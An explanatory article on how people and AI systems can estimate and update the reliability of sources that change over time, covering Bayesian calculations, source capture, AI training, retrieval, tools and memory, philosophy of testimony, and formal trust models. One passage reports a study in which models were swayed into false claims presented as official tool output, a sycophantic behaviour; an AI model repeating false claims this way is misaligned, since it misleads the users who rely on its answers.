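# How AI systems should track sources whose reliability changes over time

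## What it means for a source to be reliable, and how reliability changes

A source's reliability is the degree to which its claims turn out to be correct. Historians, judges, intelligence officers and librarians all have rules for estimating it. AI systems now need such rules too, because many read web pages, call software tools and keep notes from earlier conversations, then answer people who mostly never see the originals. The estimate is hard to keep current because newspapers change hands, databases lose their maintainers, and websites fill up with copied text. A rating that was accurate two years ago may now be wrong, even though the source's name and page design haven't changed.

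### Reliability and track record

A source is anything that supplies claims to a reader or an AI system, such as a publisher, author, website, database, tool or another model. Its reliability is the probability that its claims are correct, for a given topic and period. Readers have to estimate this probability, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) follows a common usage in philosophy by calling the estimate "trust". A source's reliability can fall suddenly while trust in it stays the same.

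Most estimates of reliability are based on a source's track record, which is how its past claims compare with what later proved true. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, illustrate the method with a new pregnancy test. Before selling the test, the maker tries it on many women and waits to see which of them are pregnant. The hit rate is the share of pregnant women who test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-pregnant women who do. Dividing the hit rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

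The same counting works for a weather service or a news site, as long as someone records the outcomes. For many claims, this never happens. A court, for example, hears a witness once, about one event. Hahn and colleagues note that a reader with no record to go on can assume an unknown source is moderately accurate (66% in their simulations), because people would hardly bother to talk to one another if what they said were no more accurate than chance.

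Even a good record covers only the task that produced it. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, cite tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, on puzzles about rearranging blocks. When the experimenters asked GPT-4 for a plan, its first attempt was valid in 40 of 100 problems, according to a separate checking program. When they asked it to judge plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones and rejected only 1 of 55 valid ones. It therefore judged 61 of 100 plans correctly, but that figure is close to useless because its approvals and rejections differ so much as evidence. The error rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for approvals, which are almost no evidence that a plan is valid, and about 8.6 for rejections, which are good evidence that a plan is invalid.

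Wikipedia's volunteer editors treat the New York Post as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on other subjects, according to the encyclopedia article *Perennial sources list*. Under the rules of the editors' public summary, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a rating should change when a newer discussion weighs new evidence and reaches a different consensus. Whether the New York Post is reliable therefore depends on the subject and the date.

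Two reports are independent if, given the truth, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Ten sites that reprint the same agency story are not independent. To tell whether reports are independent, a reader needs their provenance, the recorded path of a claim from its first observer to the text being read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a vocabulary for such records. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing", and lists assessing reliability as one use of that information.

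### What an old rating costs

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, meaning that a reader gives it one chance in five before hearing any report. A source then asserts it. The source is right 90% of the time and errs equally often on true and false claims, so it affirms a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

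0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Now let the source fall to 60% without the reader noticing. The correct figure becomes

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27.

The reader still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, even though the report has barely changed its probability. The damage is easier to see in counts of claims, so the table uses 1,000 hypothetical claims of this sort, 200 true and 800 false, with a verdict from the source on each.

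| Source's current reliability | Likelihood ratio | True claims affirmed | False claims affirmed | Share of affirmed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 75% | 3 | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 400 | 20% |

A reader who still uses the 90% rating after the fall to 60% will expect about 305 of the 440 affirmed claims to be true, but only 120 are. At 50%, the source's reports are no more informative than a coin toss. Reliability can also fall below 50%. Merdes and colleagues mention a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale mixed up, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. A reader who knew about the mix-up could still use the instrument by believing the opposite of its readings, while one who relied on the old rating would do better to ignore it.

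How much an outdated rating matters depends on how probable the claim already seemed. If the reader gave the claim a probability of 0.8, rating a source at 90% after it has fallen to 60% produces 0.97 instead of 0.86, which will seldom change a decision. The error does more harm with surprising claims, which are the ones for which people most want a source. An outdated rating can also make readers trust a source too little. If a source has improved from 60% to 90% but keeps its old rating, a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.2 will end up at 0.27 when 0.69 is warranted.

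Assuming equal error rates simplifies the arithmetic, but the GPT-4 judge's error rates are far from equal. A source like that needs two reliability numbers, one for its affirmations and one for its denials.

### How sources change

Drift is a gradual change in a source's reliability that no single event causes. It can happen when budgets shrink, editors check less, or a volunteer database accumulates entries that nobody revisits. Since no date marks the change, the natural response is to give outcomes less weight as they age, and Samani and Atkeson point to established statistical methods for doing this.

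Other changes happen at an identifiable time, such as when a source gets a new owner, loses its experienced staff, or turns to automated writing. The technology site CNET, for example, was sold in 2020 and began publishing machine-written articles in 2022. The record from before such an event in effect describes a different source with the same name, and averaging it with the later record hides the change. If checkers had found a site right on 90% of 900 claims under its old owner and on 60% of the first 100 under the new one, its overall accuracy would still be 87%.

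In capture, a party with its own aims gains control of a source and uses the trust the source had earned. Unlike in ordinary decline, someone chooses the errors. A careless new owner will make mistakes all over the site, and spot checks should find some of them fairly soon. A captor has good reason to keep the weather and football results accurate and falsify only the few matters at stake. The source's overall track record then stays excellent, which makes the false claims more believable. Rating the source separately by topic would help, but only if someone is checking the topics the captor falsifies.

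Sometimes a source becomes outdated because the world has changed, even though the source has not. A page that gave the correct tax rate for 2023 is still an accurate record of 2023, but a reader who wants this year's rate will get a wrong answer from it. The publisher should not be rated less reliable for this, because the error comes from applying the claim to the wrong year. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), on search systems that supply text to AI models, found that even recently published pages can contain outdated information. The system it describes estimates which period the content refers to and when the information will expire for the question at hand. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated notes in AI memory, adds that an old note can match a question perfectly, so a search by relevance will keep fetching it. Deleting the note may also be a mistake,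 since people ask about the past too.

To the user all of these look the same at first, namely like a wrong answer.

### Where an AI system meets its sources

A language model gets information from sources through its training data, the documents it retrieves, the outputs of its tools and its stored memory. It can act on a changed assessment of a source much faster for some of these than for others.

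Training data is the slowest to correct when a source proves unreliable. Training turns text from a vast number of sites into numerical weights, which don't record what came from which site. If a developer later decides that a site was unreliable, the exact way to remove its influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) that this is inefficient, especially for large models. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the existing weights to approximate the same result. But even a perfect removal leaves whatever the model also learned from other documents, so removing the original source of a false claim would accomplish little if other sites had already copied it.

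Training might teach a model about sources as well as facts. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers attached each document's web address to its text, and the model learned more from the same amount of data. They hypothesise that the model may have learned to favour useful sources, or that the addresses may only have helped it group similar documents, without learning which groups were good. Labels that named only a document's topic worked about as well as addresses, which fits the second hypothesis at least as well as the first.

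Retrieval is much quicker to update. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model fetches documents and reads them in its prompt before answering. Whoever runs the search can demote a site and see the effect on the next query. Deciding which sites to demote is harder. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* reports that a fixed grade for each category of source was not enough. Some sources in a low category gave reliable information on their own subject, and the system did better when it also considered who produced the source and how well it fit the question.

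Tool outputs are the results a model gets when it calls a calculator, a database or another program. A developer can disconnect a faulty tool at once, and a model can discount it in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, suggests that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from poor websites. But many tools only relay content from websites, and the tool's name can make that content seem more reliable than it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims swayed models especially strongly when the prompt presented them as the official output of a lookup tool.

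In the same experiments, models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy. One line of text can therefore change a model's trust in a source immediately, but someone still has to know the source's current accuracy and write that line.

Stored memory consists of the notes a system keeps from one session to the next. Notes are quick to delete, but the system needs to know where they came from to tell which ones to delete. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compares a plain store with a labelled one. In the plain store, notes carry no source, and a note made by merging two others looks like a new one. In the labelled store, anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session is marked untrusted, carries the document's identifier and expires after 20 sessions. A merged note takes the lowest trust level and earliest expiry among its parts,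 and keeps all their sources. If a document later proves false, the system can at least find the notes that depend on it.

A model may still repeat an outdated note after someone has found it and added a correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65, and every error was the outdated answer. Training may explain part of this, because the outdated facts were often true in the real world (Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*) and the replacements were invented.

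The effect of a correction can also fade during a conversation. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how strongly eight models depended on an old value and on its replacement. At the moment of correction, all eight depended more on the new value. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old one. *STALE* (2026), a test of 400 scenarios where new information implicitly invalidates an old memory, found that a model can recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the updated belief.

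### Weighting, updating and explaining

A system that uses sources whose reliability changes has to weight them by deciding how far each report should move its belief. In one test in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory that weighted each observation by its source's true reliability scored 100, while one that always kept the latest value scored 74.3 and one that kept the most frequent value scored 48.2. The test supplied the true reliabilities, which a deployed system has to estimate.

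An AI system also has to update the weight it gives each source as evidence of change comes in. It has to do this quickly enough to notice when a source has been sold or captured, without disregarding a good record because of one mistake. When a weight changes, the system has to revisit the conclusions it reached using the old one.

An AI system also has to explain to users which sources an answer rests on and why it trusts them. A log of what the model read is not enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what AI agents do, distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that led to it. For example, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false note in memory can cause an action without providing any evidence for it.

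## Philosophical arguments about when to believe what others say

Suppose a woman has read a local newspaper for ten years and has found it right almost every time she could check. In January a new owner buys the paper, fires most of the reporters and fills the site with articles that nobody checks. The name and design stay the same, and nobody tells her about the sale. In March the paper reports that the county will close a bridge for the summer, and she believes it. Is her belief justified?

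Philosophers discuss such questions under the heading of testimony, which covers any assertion one party makes to another. A belief is justified when the person who holds it has adequate grounds for it, even if it turns out to be false. The reader could therefore be justified in believing the paper even though it has become unreliable. Whether she is depends partly on what entitled her to believe it before January.

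### Reasons to believe a speaker

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from the hearer's own perception, memory and inference. David Hume gave the best-known early version of this view in 1748, when he argued that people believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports match the facts.

Hardly anyone has checked enough reports to know that other people are generally reliable. C. A. J. Coady pressed this difficulty in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates it. To confirm what Alice said, I might ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is honest, I might ask Carly. To check Carly, I must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, which begins a regress. I also could not personally verify a fair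 sample of what people have told me about history or medicine.

Some philosophers argue that hearers must have a right to believe without checking, since otherwise almost nobody would learn anything from anyone. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) replies that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular claim, a position called local reductionism. A newspaper reader, for example, can get such grounds by driving to the roads that the paper has reported closed. Fricker agrees that global reductionism, the project of showing from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, is hopeless, partly because children learn language by simply believing adults.

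Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy with respect to a single utterance when the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. A newspaper can meet this definition in December and fail it in March. Someone who is wrong about most things can still meet it when she says what she had for breakfast.

Fricker argues that hearers may presume, without investigating, that a speaker is sincere and also competent on everyday matters such as the speaker's own name or workplace, as long as they keep watching for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. On subjects where people are often wrong, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities.

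She also ranks a track record alone below an explanation of why the speaker says what she says. In a footnote she recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food every morning because food has always come, until the day its feeder kills it. The feeder's record was perfect until then, but the chicken needed to know why it was being fed. The newspaper reader who knows only that the paper has been right for ten years is not much better placed. If she knows it was right because six reporters sat through council meetings, she can watch for whether they still do.

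Critics object that a three-year-old has no such grounds for believing her parents, yet surely learns from them. Fricker replies that children seem to understand lying very early, and that anyone who still finds her standard too high may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. In later work she exempted young children from her standard but kept it for adults.

A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems to lack grounds for believing the answer, but reductionists can point to general background evidence. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that people seldom gain by lying about such things and that hearers can dismiss absurd answers, such as a report of a July snowstorm in Miami Beach. Much of the web consists of large communities where speakers can stay anonymous, and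 the entry adds that the fear of losing one's reputation does much less to keep speakers honest in such communities.

### A right to believe

Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe what others say by default. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, compared testimony with perception. People use their eyesight without first proving it reliable, and Reid thought nature had likewise disposed them to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge's modern version is the Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001) quotes and discusses the principle in *Experts*.

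Such a reason is called a defeater. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, explains that the original ground for a belief remains after defeat but no longer justifies the belief. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, as when the reader sees a county notice saying that the bridge will stay open. An undercutting defeater, such as news of the sale, gives her reason to doubt the connection between the report and the truth, which would leave her with no idea whether the bridge is closing. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because they don't contradict the claim.

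Coady offered another argument for a general right to believe what others say. He argued that if a community's utterances bore no regular relation to the facts, outsiders could not identify them as reports, so a shared language guarantees some reliability. Fricker accepts that there is a minimum but thinks it is low and puts no limit on how often any one member may lie. This seems right, and it makes the argument of little use to the newspaper reader, because her paper could print only falsehoods while the community as a whole remained reliable enough to share a language.

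The main objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, that describes tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence that the notebook is false, and no reason to think that aliens keep honest diaries or even use English words in the usual way. Believing the notebook seems irrational, but non-reductionism appears to allow it.

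Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, defend a stricter non-reductionism in which the hearer must also be alert enough to notice any defeaters. Polyanna, a character Goldberg invented, fails this requirement because she thinks the best of everyone and would believe any speaker whatever the warning signs. The requirement helps less with the notebook, where there are no signs either way.

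Fricker had already argued that a right with this condition hardly lets the hearer presume anything, because watching for signs of untrustworthiness is much the same as assessing the speaker. In practice, the two sides now largely agree. Both hold that the newspaper reader should believe the bridge report while staying alert to signs that it is untrustworthy, but they disagree about whether her evidence or a standing right justifies her.

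### Views that also require a reliable speaker

Lackey's own view, which she set out in *It Takes Two to Tango*, is that the hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make believing the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must also actually be reliable. The notebook case fails the first requirement, and the changed newspaper case fails the second.

A toddler may not have even slight reasons for believing a speaker. Lackey replies that a child who cannot appreciate reasons for believing a speaker cannot appreciate reasons against it either, so the non-reductionist's condition "unless there are defeaters" faces the same problem. This reply does not solve the problem for either view.

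A more serious problem is that the newspaper reader loses her justification on the day the paper becomes unreliable, though nothing on her side has changed. Sanford Goldberg accepts a similar result in *Relying on Others* (2010), where he argues that the process producing a hearer's belief extends into the informant's mind, so a careless informant can make the hearer's belief unjustified. Malmgren's review of the book questions this with the case of a notorious liar who accidentally tells the truth once. The hearer plainly doesn't gain knowledge, but she may still be justified, because justification seems to concern how a person handles the information that reaches her, and she may have handled it perfectly well. Malmgren seems more persuasive on this point.

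### Does watching for signs of trouble work?

Fricker's and Goldberg's accounts both require hearers to be able to notice signs that a speaker is unreliable. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" that protect them from misinformation. Some of these may draw on abilities that people also use to choose partners for cooperation, such as watching for cheats. This is a claim about psychology, and it doesn't show that vigilance helps justify what people believe. Herbert (2025) points out in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that people also pull faces when they open tight jars, although doing so doesn't help them open the jars.

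Experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting liars. In a typical experiment, people watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of 384 research samples found accuracy within a few percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than blind trust.

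Herbert goes further and argues that monitoring would be redundant even if it worked, because social norms keep most speakers honest and believing everyone already yields mostly true beliefs. Some arithmetic supports him, at least for monitoring a speaker's manner. Michaelian uses a generous detection rate of 57%. If that rate applies equally to truths and lies, and 90% of statements are true, then 92% of the statements that a watchful listener accepts will be true, compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything. To gain those two percentage points, she has to reject 43% of the true statements.

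But the argument depends on how many of the statements are true. Herbert stresses that a method's reliability depends on its surroundings, just as good eyesight fails in fog. After the sale, the newspaper reader faces a different mix of true and false statements. Studying faces is impossible with written sources, and it would still help little with speakers. If half the statements were false, the same listener would be right about 57% of what she accepted. The reader would do better to compare new reports with what she already knows and to notice who owns the paper, though Herbert concedes that experiments on lying can hardly test how well comparing reports with prior knowledge works.

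### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Once the reader suspects a change, she needs a way to judge the paper against a rival that contradicts it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between disagreeing experts: their track records, appraisals and credentials, the agreement of other experts, their interests and biases, and the arguments they give. The first three are the most likely to mislead her about a source that has changed.

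Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts. He argues that novices can check these records because claims that only experts can judge today often become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. The same delay makes track records misleading when a source changes. If a forecasting group's predictions take two years to come due and its staff have just been replaced, its current record reflects only the old staff, and the new staff's first failures won't show up for another two years.

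Credentials can be even more out of date. Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a sign that established experts once tested the holder and were satisfied. It doesn't show whether the holder has lost skills since then. The problem is worse for organisations, because a newspaper can keep a prize after the people who earned it have left.

The agreement of others adds support only if those others would sometimes have caught the error. Goldman states the condition in terms of probability. If X has asserted a claim, then Y's agreement is further evidence only when

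P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false).

If a newspaper is 90% accurate, its report of a claim might be nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. A website that reprints 80% of the paper's stories, whether true or false, adds no evidence, because its agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.8, or 1. A second, equally accurate newspaper with independent reporters would raise the ratio to 81. If the first paper's accuracy falls to 60%, its ratio drops to 1.5, and even a hundred reprinting websites will not raise it, though the reader sees as much agreement as before. People who follow an expert's opinion can add evidence if they think critically about it, for instance by looking for objections the expert missed.

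Knowing a source's interests can alert a reader to unreliability earlier. If the newspaper's new owner has a stake in the bridge contract, she has a reason to doubt the paper before it has printed any errors. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer-drug research, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap doesn't prove distortion, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs. The reader also has to find out who the owner is, and a party that has captured a source will usually prefer to keep that hidden.

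A source's arguments are the most current evidence of its reliability, because they come from whoever runs it now. A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she may notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman takes this as a modest sign of expertise. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can give without knowing much. AI has made smooth text even easier to produce.

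### Trusting and relying

Scoring a newspaper in these ways treats it rather like an instrument, and several philosophers think trust involves more than that. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

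In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley used commitments to explain the difference between trust and mere reliance. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular walks to set their clocks, but he had made no commitment to them. A newspaper that publishes a corrections policy has promised to correct its errors, and an owner who quietly stops checking for them breaks that promise. Onora O'Neill warns against wanting more trust for its own sake. She argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest, which takes evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand.

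An AI model can rely on a source, in that its answers can depend on the source being right, but it is less clear whether a model can trust one. A model can use the information that a publisher has promised corrections, which may come close to trust as Hawley describes it if using the information amounts to believing it. It is much harder to say what it would mean to betray a model, so "reliance" is the safer word on Baier's account. Trust in the thinner sense, an estimate of how reliable a source is, requires only reliance.

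A speaker's commitments and motives still matter to the estimate. Fricker denies that a listener learns from testimony if the listener only correlates speakers' sounds with the state of the world, without treating the speakers as agents. She calls this a "barometer" approach. An AI system that only counted a source's correct answers would be taking this approach. It would have little warning of a new owner's intentions, just as Russell's chicken had little warning that the man who fed it every day would kill it.

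Too little trust can also do harm. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that a hearer who gives a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice wrongs her. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom the jury disbelieves despite the evidence. She does not count innocent mistakes as injustice, so a source that has improved but still has a low rating is not necessarily a victim of it. But if nobody has ever checked a community's newspapers, a rule that requires a long record will continue to exclude them, and prejudice may be the reason nobody checked. People also disagree politically about who should set such rules.

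### How long the newspaper reader stays justified

The views differ on the case of the woman and her newspaper. Suppose the sale becomes public in April, but she doesn't hear about it until May.

| View | March: no sign has reached her | April: she has missed the news | May: she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reductionism | Justified, given the paper's record, if she is watching for trouble | Unjustified if a watchful reader would have noticed | Unjustified |
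| Presumptive right alone | Justified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Presumptive right with alertness | Justified if she is alert | Unjustified if an alert reader would have noticed | Unjustified |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Unjustified, because the paper is now unreliable | Unjustified | Unjustified |

The second row follows Herbert's reading of Burge, in which only reasons the hearer actually has can defeat her entitlement. The hybrid verdict is useful to an outsider assessing her beliefs, but she can't act on it because she can't detect when her justification ends. The alertness condition is the most helpful of the four for a reader deciding what to do.

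A newspaper reader might argue that if her paper had become less reliable, she would have heard by now. Goldberg calls such support "coverage", and *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) examines when people may count on it. Someone must be likely to discover the news and report it quickly, and the report must be likely to reach the person concerned. Levy thinks these conditions hold for the broad outlines of science that matter to public policy, but not for small or obscure changes, such as a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini.

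The same test can be applied to news about sources. If there is a 10% chance that a source has declined this year, and the reader would have heard of a decline with probability 0.9, as may be true for a national broadcaster, then hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If she would have heard with probability 0.1, as may be true for a volunteer database, the chance is still about 9%. Her own case is difficult because a local newspaper is the outlet most likely to report its own sale.

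Coverage also leaves open how long "by now" is. These philosophers could all agree that a false report about the bridge gives her a reason to doubt the newspaper, yet disagree about whether she should stop relying on it after one such error or five, because their arguments concern what counts as a reason. To choose between one and five, she would need to know how often reliable newspapers make mistakes and how often they become unreliable.

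## Bayesian models that update belief and trust together

In March, the newspaper reader can't check whether the county will close the bridge in the summer, but she has some idea of how likely a closure is. The newspaper's report can therefore change both that estimate and her trust in the newspaper. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who doubts that vaccines cause autism and then sees an acquaintance say online that they do. If Anna had thought the acquaintance highly reliable, she should now find the claim a little more likely and trust the acquaintance a little less. She has to revise her belief and her trust at once because how far each should move depends on the other.

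### A source that is either perfect or random

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple way to update belief and trust together in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The reader starts with two probabilities: *h*, that the claim is true, and *r*, that the source is reliable. In this model, a reliable source never makes a mistake. Any other source is a randomiser, which says yes with probability *a* whether the claim is true or false.

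Suppose the source says yes. There are three ways this could have happened:

- The claim is true and the source is perfect, with probability hr.
- The claim is true and a randomiser happened to say yes, with probability h(1 − r)a.
- The claim is false and a randomiser happened to say yes, with probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a.

The new belief is the share of the total in which the claim is true, and the new trust is the share in which the source is perfect:

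P′(H) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / {h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a}

P′(REL) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

(Some stored copies of the paper by Merdes and colleagues misplace the brackets in the first formula, though its appendix has them right.)

Suppose a reader gives a bridge closure a probability of 0.1 and the newspaper reporting it a 0.7 probability of being reliable. An unreliable newspaper answers at random and reports a closure half the time. The probability of getting this report is then 0.07 from a reliable newspaper when the bridge will close, 0.015 from an unreliable one when it will close, and 0.135 from an unreliable one when it won't, which adds up to 0.22. Her belief in the closure rises from 0.1 to 0.085/0.22, or about 0.39, and her trust in the newspaper falls from 0.7 to 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. This update lowers her trust by the same amount even if the report is correct.

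A perfect source says yes to this claim with probability *h*, and a randomiser says yes with probability *a*, so a yes raises trust when *h* is greater than *a* and lowers it when *h* is smaller. The choice of *a* is therefore very important. Bovens and Hartmann use 0.5 by default, but a careless newspaper could print thousands of different stories and would rarely happen to report that this particular bridge had closed. With *a* at 0.05, the same report raises the reader's trust to 0.82 and her belief to 0.84. Merdes and colleagues accept that real sources don't answer at random, but they defend the randomiser as a way to represent the reader's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its reports.

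Trust can recover when other sources agree. Suppose a is back at 0.5, and a second newspaper and then a third also report the closure. Both are independent of the first and equally trusted. The reader's trust in the first paper rises from 0.32 to 0.64 and then to 0.78, higher than where it began. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) found this fall and recovery in people's ratings of sources in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*.

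### A source with any degree of reliability

Erik Olsson's model, published in 2011, drops the assumption that a source is either perfect or useless. A source is right with some probability x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At 0 it is a systematic liar, and a reader who knew this could reverse its reports, as with the mixed-up measuring instrument. The reader doesn't know x, so she keeps a distribution τ(x), which records how plausible she finds each value. If M is the mean of that distribution, a yes changes her belief and her distribution as follows:

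P′(H) = Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

τ′(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

The second formula gives more weight to high values of x when the report fits what the reader already believed, and more to low values when it doesn't.

The two models can give the same result despite their different assumptions. In the first model, a trust of 0.7 implies that the source is right 85% of the time, because a randomiser with a = 0.5 is right half the time by chance. In Olsson's model, a reader whose distribution has a mean of 0.85 raises her belief in the closure from 0.1 to 0.39, as in the first model.

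Olsson's reader updates her trust differently, and how much it changes depends on how sure of it she was. Merdes and colleagues use beta distributions, whose two parameters act roughly like counts of right and wrong answers. With a beta(17, 3) distribution, the surprising report lowers the mean from 0.85 to 0.83, whereas in the Bovens and Hartmann model it lowers the source's chance of being right from 0.85 to 0.66. A reader who is mostly guessing might start with a beta(2, 1) distribution, and her mean would fall from 0.67 to 0.55. Olsson's reader can therefore treat a familiar source differently from an unfamiliar one, which a single number for trust doesn't allow.

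| | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| What a source can be | Perfect or a randomiser | Right with any probability from 0 to 1 |
| What the reader keeps | One probability | A distribution over reliabilities |
| Effect of a report from the worst possible source | None | Belief moves the opposite way |
| The same source answers yes, no, yes to one question | It must be a randomiser, so belief returns to its starting value | Many reliabilities remain possible |
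| Usual handling of several reports from one source | All in one calculation | One at a time |

The two methods in the last row give different results. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 and a beta(2, 1) distribution for the source's reliability, and the source says yes to the same question three times. If she processes all three reports together, which Merdes and colleagues call the global method, her belief rises to 0.80. If she updates after each report and then forgets it, which they call the local method, her belief rises to 0.90. The local method counts some evidence twice. The first yes raises her belief, which makes the second yes look like evidence that the source is reliable, and her increased trust then gives the third yes more weight. The local result can also depend on the order of the reports.

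Merdes and colleagues consider the global method the correct one but unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time. An AI system with a complete log could do this.

Both models are about sources that vouch for a claim themselves, such as a doctor who says that a patient has a disease. A doctor who reads out a laboratory result is passing on evidence instead. Bovens and Hartmann's model can handle this second case with an extra variable for the evidence, but it is less clear how Olsson's could.

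### Does revising trust make beliefs more accurate?

Merdes and colleagues tested local versions of both models on simulated readers. In each run, one source made ten reports about a claim that was either true or false. The researchers varied the source's chance of being right and the base rate, which is how often the claim was true, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They scored each reader by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

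Two other readers served as comparisons, one who always kept her trust at 0.66 and an ideal reader who knew the source's true reliability. In the first experiment, every reader began with a belief of 0.5 in the claim.

The reader with fixed trust did about as well as the two who revised theirs. The Bovens and Hartmann reader and the Olsson reader had almost identical results, although a starting trust of 0.66 implies a source that is right 83% of the time in one model and about 67% in the other. None of the three coped with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent a liar, but the simulated readers who used it didn't learn that their source was one.

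Applying Olsson's formulas one report at a time shows why. In the table, a source answers yes to the same question three times. Both readers start with a beta(2, 1) distribution, but one gives the claim an even chance and the other thinks it very unlikely.

| Yes reports so far | Belief, starting at 0.5 | Trust | Belief, starting at 0.05 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.67 |
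| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.081 | 0.37 |

The open-minded reader reaches these numbers whether the source is honest and the claim is true, or the source always lies and the claim is false. She can observe only that the source is consistent, as it would be in either case. Because she trusted it a little at the start, her trust grows.

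A reader in Olsson's model can't avoid the problem by starting out neutral, because when her mean trust is 0.5, the formula leaves her belief unchanged whatever the source says.

The sceptical reader has the opposite problem if the claim is true. After two reports, her trust is below 0.5, so she takes the third yes as evidence against the claim. A reader who kept her trust at two thirds would have reached a belief of 0.30. The global method would have given 0.17, which is slow progress but in the right direction.

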